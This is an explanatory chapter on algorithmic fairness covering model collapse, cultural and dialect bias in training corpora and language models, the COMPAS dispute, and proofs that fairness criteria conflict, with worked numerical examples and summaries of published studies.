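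Suppose a job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Employers cannot see who is trained, so they rely on a test. Trained people get a clear pass 30% of the time, untrained people get a clear fail 60% of the time, and all other results are unclear. Employers always hire after a clear pass, but after an unclear result they hire only if the applicant is more likely than not to be trained.

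If employers trust a group enough to hire its members when their results are unclear, training raises a person's chance of a job from 40% to 100%. That increase is worth $6,000, so 60% of the group train. Of those with unclear results, 72% are then trained, so employers are right to hire them. If employers distrust a group and reject its members when their results are unclear, training raises the chance only from 0% to 30%. That increase is worth $3,000, so 30% train. Only 43% of those with unclear results are then trained, so employers are right to reject them. A model that learned from either group's records would also be accurate.

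This result holds only if people know how employers will judge them and can still decide whether to train. Coate and Loury also found that requiring employers to hire from both groups at equal rates may not end the stereotype. To meet the requirement, employers may lower their standard for the distrusted group so far that its members have little reason to train.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, apply similar reasoning to classifiers. In their model, a person complies with a requirement if

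benefit of a favourable decision × (chance of it if complying − chance of it if not) ≥ cost of complying

Suppose the two chances are 80% and 30% in both groups, and the benefit is $1,000. People then comply if doing so costs them at most $500. If costs are spread evenly from $0 to $1,000 in group A and from $0 to $2,000 in group B, half of A and a quarter of B comply. The classifier therefore helps determine the base rates, which are held fixed in the well-known proofs that fairness measures conflict.

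Penn and Patty prove that an institution can remove one such conflict by adjusting the benefits until the base rates are equal. In the example, it would have to make a favourable decision worth $2,000 to people in B and $1,000 to people in A. The benefits must always be unequal when one group faces higher costs throughout, as B does here, but in other cases they may not need to be. The argument applies to choices people have yet to make, such as whether to pay a tax, and Penn and Patty exclude criminal history and medical diagnoses because a classifier cannot change them.

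### Models trained on other models' output

Text and images from generative models end up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. Suppose 30% of human-written stories about doctors call the doctor "she" and the rest "he". A model can learn this proportion exactly and still write "she" less often, because developers often make generators favour more likely words. A temperature setting of 0.5, for example, squares the odds, so 3 to 7 becomes 9 to 49 and the model writes "she" in 16% of its stories. If a second model learns only from those stories and uses the same setting, it writes "she" in 3% of its own, and a third model trained the same way on the second model's stories does so in 0.1%.

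Sampling can also eliminate rare material by chance. If 1% of the texts a model generates are in a minority dialect and the next model trains on 100 of them, there is a 37% chance that none are in that dialect. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output lost the rare parts of the original data first.

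These results are most severe when each model learns only from the previous one's output. In the doctor example, if human-written stories always make up half of the training data, the share of "she" in the full training data settles near 17% instead of vanishing, although the models write "she" only 4% of the time. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models did not collapse when developers kept the original data and added generated data to it.

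## What cultural assumptions do language and image models absorb?

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, called a corpus. Few of the people who wrote that text were thinking about loans or job applicants, but their writing still reflects whom they expected to be a doctor, a cook or a criminal. Developers then train the model further on people's judgments of its answers and compare versions on standard tests. At each stage, someone chooses whose language, opinions and knowledge to use.

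### Which text reaches the model

What models absorb is limited first by what text exists. *GlotCC* (2024), which presents a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, reports that many minority languages have too little good general text on the web for building language tools. English text is also unevenly spread across countries. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines C4, a corpus of 156 billion words and word fragments used to train several early language models. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had only 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is a rough guide to where text comes from, because a Nigerian newspaper may rent space in a foreign data centre.

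C4's creators deleted every page that contained a word from a blocklist, which was first made to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other deleted pages concerned medicine, science, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation, including discussions of same-sex marriage, were especially likely to be deleted.

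| Variety of English, as classified by software | Share of its pages that the blocklist deleted | Share of the final corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% | 97.8% |

The classifying software was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are approximate. Judging by the corpus's size before and after this step, African American English would have made up about 0.11% of pages without the blocklist, so the blocklist worsened an existing shortage. An earlier filter, which kept only pages that software rated at least 99% likely to be in English, may have contributed to that shortage. Other major corpora contain similarly little of the dialect, between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents, according to research cited in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026).

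The choice of sources also affects what a corpus contains about each group. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish" or "Arab". Positive words made up 73.2% of the total for "Jewish" and 65.7% for "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. A question-answering model built on C4 also favoured Jewish people over Arabs, but Dodge and colleagues note that they did not show that the text caused this.

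### Who supplies the labels and the judgments

Image models learn from labeled pictures, and annotators can use only the categories they receive. ImageNet, a collection of photographs that shaped modern image recognition, took its categories from a database of English words. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues reviewed ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people and found that 1,593 were offensive or sensitive. Of the rest, only 158 described something a picture could clearly show.

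The instructions annotators receive also affect the labels a model learns from. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when told its dialect. Models trained on labels collected without this information were up to twice as likely to flag these tweets as they were to flag others.

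Chatbots also learn from preferences. Annotators compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, usually with this formula:

probability that people prefer answer A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, the blunt answer's score is 0.41 higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Unless they limit how far the chatbot moves from its earlier behaviour, it will be blunt almost every time. This exaggerates the majority's taste, much as happened with the cooking labels in an earlier section.

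The annotators' nationalities do not show whose preferences a model has learned. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Among the 19 who answered a survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. But OpenAI wrote the contractors' instructions and chose them partly because their judgments agreed with its researchers' own. Reward models may also handle some dialects badly. Haq and Saldías report a study in which these models were on average 4% less accurate on text in African American English.

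Developers often choose between versions of a model by their scores on knowledge tests. *Global MMLU* (2024), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, estimates that 28% of the questions in MMLU, one of the most widely used of these tests, require culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that require geographical knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. A model's score would rise if it improved on American law but not if it improved on Indonesian law.

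### How word counts become associations

Older language software represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the words that appear near it. Suppose a corpus gives the following counts.

| Invented figures | Times near "work" | Times near "children" |
|---|---|---|
| John | 40 | 30 |
| Amy | 30 | 40 |
| manager | 50 | 0 |
| parent | 0 | 50 |

Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how alike two words are. It multiplies their counts column by column, adds the results and divides by the product of the two words' lengths. A word's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 50 for every word here. The similarity of "John" and "manager" is (40 × 50 + 30 × 0) ÷ (50 × 50) = 0.8, and that of "John" and "parent" is 0.6. For "Amy", the similarity is 0.6 with "manager" and 0.8 with "parent". "John" and "manager" are similar because both occur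 near "work", even if no sentence in the corpus is about a manager called John.

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) builds a test from such comparisons. For each name, the test subtracts the average similarity to family words from the average similarity to career words, which gives +0.2 for "John" and −0.2 for "Amy". The effect size is the difference between the men's and women's averages, divided by the standard deviation across all the names. Here it is 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, the highest possible value. Comparing one man's name with one woman's always gives 2 or −2 if their scores differ, so the paper uses eight names for each sex.

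"Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases" took its word lists from research on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words when two categories share a key. In embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text, men's names were closer to career words and women's names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Flower names were closer to pleasant words than insect names were (1.50), and European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were (1.41). The researchers left out some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus.

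The method also recovered facts. Across 50 occupations, the strength of a job's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of its workers who were women. An embedding thus stores accurate information about jobs in the same form as prejudice about names, with nothing to distinguish the two. The effect sizes should be interpreted cautiously because *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that this test systematically overestimates bias.

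### A stereotype that the census contradicts

Age is a clearer case of error. US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. Yet Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan found in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Nature, 2025) that women looked younger than men across occupations and social roles in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The gap was widest for well-paid, high-status occupations, and nine language models contained the same association of women with youth.

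In an experiment with 459 Americans, searching Google for images of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences. When ChatGPT wrote résumés, it made women younger and less experienced than men, and when it evaluated résumés, it rated older men higher. A model that copied the real workforce would not do this, so the problem here lies in the training data as well as in the society it describes.

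### Models that pass explicit tests

By 2024, leading chatbots rarely endorsed a stereotype when asked about it directly. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in a standard bias test. They then gave eight models an indirect task, in work published in a journal the following year. Each model received a shuffled list of words and had to write one of two labels beside each word.

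The score is the share of words given the stereotyped label in one set, plus the same share in the other set, minus 1. In one response, GPT-4 wrote "boy" beside five of seven science subjects and "girl" beside five of seven humanities subjects, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. Random labelling averages 0, and complete stereotyping gives 1.

Across 33,600 prompts, the models showed biased associations on 19 of 21 topics, although on sexual orientation the bias favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. In one example, GPT-4 attached "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones. Other uses of colour words, as in "a black mood", may explain part of this association, which was weaker but still present when the researchers used African names instead. Since the instructions allow only two labels, the scores measure which label a model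 picks when it has to choose, not whether it would produce the stereotype on its own.

Many newer models can write out reasoning before they answer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the task on 15 of the topics with and without this step.

| Average association score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
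|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| All models | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole drop. The Claude result is better evidence because it compares the same model with the setting on and off.

Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. The verb "cause" is neutral but usually appears beside bad things, such as damage, while "restore" appears beside good ones. Models linked these verbs to unpleasant and pleasant words about as strongly with reasoning as without it. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may help some models apply the values their developers taught them, which cover race and gender but not verbs. They also acknowledge that these models may score lower on this task yet remain biased in other ways.

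### Judging people by their dialect

A model can react to a group that the prompt doesn't name. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One pair begins "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared how likely 12 versions of five models were to continue with particular adjectives. They also used unpaired tweets, since people who speak different dialects may write about different things.

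GPT-4 linked African American English most strongly to adjectives that included "suspicious" and "aggressive", but when the prompts named African Americans, the adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". In invented trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. In invented murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. They also matched speakers of the dialect to less prestigious jobs. Larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this prejudice, and training on human feedback did not significantly reduce it.

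These averages include models as old as GPT-2, but the effect also appears in newer ones. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 8B to rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The models rated the African American English versions lower on intelligence and politeness and higher on aggression. The gaps grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when ranking job candidates. Naming the dialect widened the gaps further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues got favourable answers when they named the group.

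Models may also steer writers towards the standard dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that six models all rated standard English as the more likely continuation, even after a passage in African American English. This preference is not inevitable. On a multiple-choice version of the task, Phi-4 chose standard English 59.9% of the time after such a passage, but Gemma-3 chose African American English 63.4% of the time.

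### Do associations predict decisions?

Association tests are easy to run, but their results matter most if they indicate how a model will treat people. Lin and Li (2025), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, warn that a model's associations often differ from its behaviour, and treat the text it writes and the decisions it makes as separate evidence. In one of their examples, a student reference letter for Kelly, a woman, praises her interpersonal skills, while one for Joseph calls him "a natural leader".

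Bai and colleagues tested decisions directly. In one task, a model wrote short profiles of a couple, Ben and Julia, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Decisions like these were biased on most topics, but less strongly than the associations. For GPT-4, a one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. If the chance would otherwise be 50%, this raises it to 73%.

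That is a strong link, but the researchers measured both things in the same prompt. GPT-4 had already written down its associations when it made the decision, so it may have matched the decision to them. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, approving of female students studying science 91% of the time. Kondapally and colleagues' results on side-by-side ratings are consistent with this.

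In most real decisions, a model also has facts to go on. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, took Americans' complaints about financial companies and told language models to rewrite each one in 36 styles while keeping every fact. The styles combined different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and a system called Jev then decided whether each complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

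Complaints written in older, better-educated and higher-class styles received slightly more generous remedies. On 1,000 complaints that Priest had kept aside for the final test, the largest gap in the rate of monetary awards was 0.47 percentage points, between GPT-4o-mini's decisions on college and high-school styles. Since only about 9% of complaints won money, the high-school style won it about 5% less often. Adding the earlier, exploratory complaints raised the largest gap to 0.84 points, this time between social classes. Whether a complaint involved a documented bank error or the customer's own mistake had 49 to 387 times the effect of the largest style gap.

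Individual decisions were less stable than these averages suggest. Two versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. If changing the style of 1,000 complaints won money for 21 people and lost it for 17, the gap between the styles would be only 0.4 points, but 38 people would get a different result. Most of the observed instability came from incidental wording and other noise rather than the social style.

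Hofmann and colleagues' larger gaps are compatible with Priest's small ones. A model judging from a tweet has only style and topic to use, whereas a complaint also contains amounts, dates and events. But Priest's styles did not include African American English, and language models wrote them, so real complainants may differ more. Some rewrites also changed a fact that could affect the remedy. One checking model found such changes in 3.3% of the rewrites and another in 11.7%, although the instability remained when Priest excluded every rewrite that either model had flagged. Audits that swap only the name on an application, covered in the section on individual decisions, test another signal.

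### Whose values, and whose categories?

Researchers can check whose values a model reflects by comparing its answers with national surveys. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Yan Tao and colleagues, 2024) put ten questions from such surveys, on subjects such as religion, trust and abortion, to five versions of GPT. The answers most resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For 71–81% of countries, telling the newer versions to answer as someone from that country brought their answers closer to its survey results.

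*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), by Esin Durmus and colleagues, found that translating a question into another language did not necessarily bring a model's answers closest to the opinions of people who speak that language. When a model was asked to answer on behalf of a particular country, its answers could rest on stereotypes about that country.

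Tests for bias also carry cultural assumptions. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) points out that a tester in the United States may not think to check for caste, so a bias against certain Indian surnames can go unnoticed. The paper proposes software that searches an embedding for groups of names with biased associations, without needing a list of groups in advance.

*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) argues that adding caste to the list would not be enough. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 36 experts on India for the paper. The usual methods depend on records describing the right person, but Indian women often share phones with relatives, so one phone's data may describe several people. The methods also depend on people being able to challenge a decision, which many in India have little power to do. Omitting caste still matters in newer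 models. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked GPT-5 to complete 105 sentences with either "Dalit", a name for the most oppressed castes, or "Brahmin", the highest caste. The model made the stereotyped choice about three quarters of the time.

### Could a model be culturally neutral?

Developers can make a model more neutral, in the sense of serving everyone equally well, by covering more dialects and testing more kinds of knowledge. Neutrality in the sense of taking no side is difficult because a model has to produce some output. For example, Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating it into English must pick one, write "they" or offer both versions.

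Averaging people's opinions does not solve the problem, because there are several ways to average. Suppose 80% of people accept divorce in a country of 10 million, and 30% do in a country of 90 million. Acceptance is 35% if every person counts equally, but 55% if every country does. A chatbot that matched one of these figures would be biased if judged against the other.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that software cannot learn what words mean without also learning a culture's associations. They define prejudice as a kind of bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences", so no purely mathematical procedure could find and remove it. Their draft title included the word "necessarily", but the published title, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, does not. One of them, Arvind Narayanan, proposes in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*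 that developers treat biases as part of the language and set up an explicit way to decide which are acceptable. Models would keep useful knowledge, such as which jobs employ mostly women, but somebody would have to decide when they may use it.

A developer could leave that decision to users by adapting the model to each of them. This works if users state their preferences. If the model instead infers their values from their country, it will be wrong about many users. In the larger country of the divorce example, it would treat everyone as rejecting divorce, although 27 million people there accept it.

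## Can one system be fair to every group at once?

A chatbot cannot match two different averages of public opinion at once, and risk scores have a similar problem with measures of fairness. The best-known case is COMPAS, a program that many US courts use when deciding bail, sentences and parole. It rates each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), does not use race as an input.

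### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests, counting any score of 5 or above as high risk. The figures in the table come from Long (2020), *Fairness in machine learning*, except for the rows marked "calculated", which are derived from the other rows.

| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
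|---|---|---|
| Rearrested (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled high risk (calculated) | 59% | 35% |
| Labelled high risk, among those with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those labelled high risk (calculated) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased against Black people because, among defendants with no new arrest, it had labelled Black defendants high risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, it had labelled white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were calibrated, since Black and white defendants with the same score went on to have new arrests at about the same rate.

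Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 Black and 349 white defendants as high risk. ProPublica divided these numbers by the 1,795 Black and 1,488 white defendants who had no new arrest, which gives 45% and 23%. As a share of everyone labelled high risk, the same mistakes come to 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. Calibration concerns how far a judge can trust a label, whereas ProPublica measured how likely COMPAS is to flag a defendant who will stay out of trouble.

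### Four kinds of criteria

ProPublica and Northpointe used two of the many fairness criteria that researchers have proposed. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven that compare groups. Most belong to one of the first three families below.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The system selects the same share of each group |
| Equal error rates | Each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate |
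| Calibration | A given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group |
| Individual fairness | Similar people receive similar scores |

Few people defend equal selection rates as a general rule, because even perfect predictions would select groups at different rates when their base rates differ. A flawless version of COMPAS would have flagged 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares individuals instead of groups. It requires that two people's scores differ no more than the people themselves do on some scale of similarity. Somebody has to choose that scale, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) notes that individual fairness is hard to put into practice.

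The conflict between fairness criteria is older than machine learning. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers who studied educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s showed that several definitions of fairness could not all hold at once.

### Why the false positive rates differ

Alexandra Chouldechova traced the COMPAS conflict to an identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

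FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags.
- p is the group's base rate.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses. The share it catches, 1 − FNR, is the true positive rate.

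The identity follows from counting the false positives in a group of N people, of whom pN have the outcome. The system correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, and that PPV and the true positive rate are both 0.7 in each group.

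| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The false positive rates differ because p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. The rates could be equal only in extreme cases, such as a system that never flags anyone wrongly. A low-risk label also means something different in each group, since 30% of the unflagged people in A have the outcome but only 13% of those in B.

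For COMPAS, the difference in the odds of a new arrest, p/(1 − p), would alone make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

### The theorem and its two exceptions

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no labels. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

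- The score is calibrated in a strict sense, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 in each group have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in each group.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every outcome perfectly.

Pleiss and colleagues give a short proof. Let a be the average score of people without the outcome, and let b be how far the average score of people with the outcome falls short of 1. The average of a calibrated score must equal the base rate. In a group with a base rate of 50%, this means that 0.5(1 − b) + 0.5a = 0.5, so b = a. In a group with a base rate of 30%, 0.3(1 − b) + 0.7a = 0.3, so b is 2.33 times a. The two groups can have the same a and the same b only if a and b are zero, which means the score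 is perfect.

Neither exception is common in practice. The theorem takes base rates as fixed, although decisions can change them, as the section on feedback explained. A developer can keep calibration and equalise one of the two averages. But Pleiss and colleagues prove that, once each group has the best available score, the developer can do no better than replace the scores of some randomly chosen people in the better-predicted group with that group's average. Few courts or hospitals would accept discarding information about people at random.

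### How close can a system get?

Small departures from exact equality may be tolerable. Andrew Bell and colleagues found in *The possibility of fairness* (2023) that allowing them can make several fairness criteria nearly compatible, especially when a model is accurate. In the example with groups A and B, if PPV and the true positive rate both rose from 70% to 95%, the false positive rates would fall to 5% and 2%, narrowing the gap between them from 17 percentage points to 3.

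Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe this relationship exactly. They assume that the outcome is yes or no and that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. Then:

miscalibration between groups + score gaps between people with the same outcome = mean squared error × (group A's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

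Both terms on the left are weighted sums, in which gaps count for more where both groups have many members. The right-hand side is called the total unfairness budget. In the example of groups A and B, flagged people get a score of 0.7 and unflagged people a score of 0.2, matching how often the outcome occurs in each category across both groups. The mean squared error is then 0.18. Group A accounts for 62.5% of the people with the outcome and 41.7% of those without it, a difference of 0.208, so the budget is 0.18 × 0.208 = 0.0375. Two thirds of it comes from the different meaning of a low-risk label in each group, and one third from the unequal false positive rates.

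With accuracy fixed, a developer can reduce one of these terms only by increasing the other. A more accurate model has a smaller budget. In experiments on COMPAS data, methods that improved one measure of fairness tended to worsen another and to enlarge the budget by making predictions less accurate. However, a small budget does not guarantee that each gap is small, because the identity adds gaps with their signs, and large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out.

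The conflict does not always arise when an outcome can take many values. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and a model's only input is whether someone earns more than $50,000. It predicts $75,000 for those who do and $25,000 for those who don't. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half the two groups have the same spread of incomes. The predictions are then right on average for both groups, and people with equal incomes always get equal predictions. All the conditions hold even though the model is imperfect and group A earns more.

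Elzayn and Goldin prove that the conflict returns if group A's share moves in only one direction as income rises and the average prediction never changes faster than income does. The second condition rules out the jump at $50,000. When an outcome can take many values, greater accuracy also may not shrink the budget.

### Why no checklist is complete

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that an auditor cannot certify that a model is fair by checking a finite list of criteria, however long. In their theorem, each criterion compares the average of some quantity between two groups, such as income or whether the model approved a loan.

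Suppose everyone in group A earns $50,000, while half of group B earns $30,000 and half earns $70,000. The two groups have the same average income, but nobody in group A earns more than $60,000, compared with 50% of group B. Other pairs of groups could match on both measures and still differ. Whenever the groups' data differ in any way, some fairness criterion fails, even if the base rates are equal.

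This is less alarming than it sounds, because the criterion that fails may concern a morally unimportant difference, and an auditor who cares about three criteria can still check all three. The undetected difference also shrinks as the auditor adds well-chosen criteria. On COMPAS data, it became too small to measure after two criteria, but these were chosen mathematically to capture the main variation in the data and are not the familiar fairness criteria.

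*The Pokémon Theorem* also rules out guaranteeing that any model is fair by removing all information about group membership from the features it uses. Suppose a share r of people who repay loans and a share d of people who default have a steady job, and these shares are the same in groups A and B. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B repay, the overall share with a steady job is 0.5r + 0.5d in A and 0.3r + 0.7d in B. These are equal only if r = d, and then having a steady job doesn't help predict repayment. The same holds for any set of features when the groups' base rates differ.

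A system can remove part of the disparity between groups, but how much must remain depends on the gap in their base rates. Suppose a model's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by 50 percentage points, and the two groups' base rates differ by 20 points. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates must then be at least 0.5 × 20 = 10 points. The theorem covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and does not apply to individual fairness.

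### Failures at the intersections of groups

A model can be fair on average to women and to Black people and still be unfair to Black women. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) shows this with an example of seven people. The version below uses larger numbers, and its outcome is whether someone repays a loan.

| People with a score of two thirds | Number | Number who repay |
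|---|---|---|
| Black men | 200 | 100 |
| Black women | 100 | 100 |
| White men | 100 | 100 |
| White women | 200 | 100 |

The score gives every borrower a two-thirds chance of repaying. Two thirds of the men repay, and the share is the same among women, Black borrowers and white borrowers, so the score is calibrated by sex and by race. But every Black woman repays, so the score understates Black women's chance of repaying by a third.

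The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, who introduced the term "intersectionality", illustrated this point with a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs when it laid off workers by seniority. The court told the plaintiffs they could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination but not a combination of the two, and noted that the company had hired women before 1964.

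Calibration for each combination of race and sex guarantees calibration for race and for sex separately, so checking the combinations is safer. But this soon becomes impractical, because ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, many with too few members to measure. Calibration for every conceivable group is impossible unless the score is perfect. For example, the score is not calibrated for the borrowers in the table who scored two thirds and then defaulted, because none of them repaid. Stewart proves that tolerating small errors hardly helps, since a score that is within five points of calibration for every group must also be within five points of the truth for every person.

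### Are equal error rates a requirement of fairness?

If the criteria conflict, it matters which of them fairness requires. Hedden tests them on a case with no apparent unfairness. Each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to a random room. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
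| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted to land heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm ignores the rooms and makes the best possible predictions. It still violates ten of the eleven criteria, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a chance of heads closer to 50%. Calibration is the only criterion it meets, so Hedden concludes that none of the others is necessary for fairness.

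Hedden admits that rooms have no history of oppression, but replies that one fair case is enough to show that a criterion is not always necessary. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether the criteria matter for real social groups. The philosophers Lazar and Stone argue that they can matter, because a model's poorer performance for a disadvantaged group may result from past injustice. On their view, such a model is unfair if its makers could improve it for that group without making its predictions unreasonably worse for other groups.

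Long argues against requiring equal false positive rates with a grading example. Two sections of a course have 30 students each. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, while in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1 and 20 in section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. Two of the 20 A papers in section 1 therefore get a B, a false positive rate of 10%. In section 2, four of the 10 A papers get a B, a rate of 40%.

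Filbert, who wrote an A paper in section 2 but got a B, complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have graded his paper the same way there. In Long's view, a difference between groups is not unfair to anyone if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group.

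The argument works for Filbert's own paper, but the example obscures why the false positive rates differ between the sections. A teacher who misjudged the same share of A papers in both sections would have equal rates. The rates differ here because good papers in section 2 looked weaker to the teacher. The A grades are also less reliable in section 2, where 60% of them are correct, compared with 90% in section 1.

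Long also argues that, to equalise false positive rates, a court would have to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same chance of a new arrest. If officials instead used the same scores to give money to high-risk defendants, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money.

Long prefers to base thresholds on the harm that mistakes cause. If wrongful detention is four times as bad as wrongful release, a court should detain only people whose risk is above 80%. If it is nine times as bad for members of one group, their threshold should be 90%. Long thinks detention may well do more harm to Black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for them regardless of base rates.

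### In defence of error rates

Deborah Hellman gives error rates a more modest role, as possible evidence of unfairness. A threshold reflects a judgment about whether it is worse to jail a harmless person or to release a dangerous one, and fairness requires the same judgment for every group. In Broward County, the false positive rate was 1.6 times the false negative rate for Black defendants, but half the false negative rate for white defendants. This difference suggests that someone may have weighed the errors differently for the two groups, but does not prove it, because the ratio also depends on base rates.

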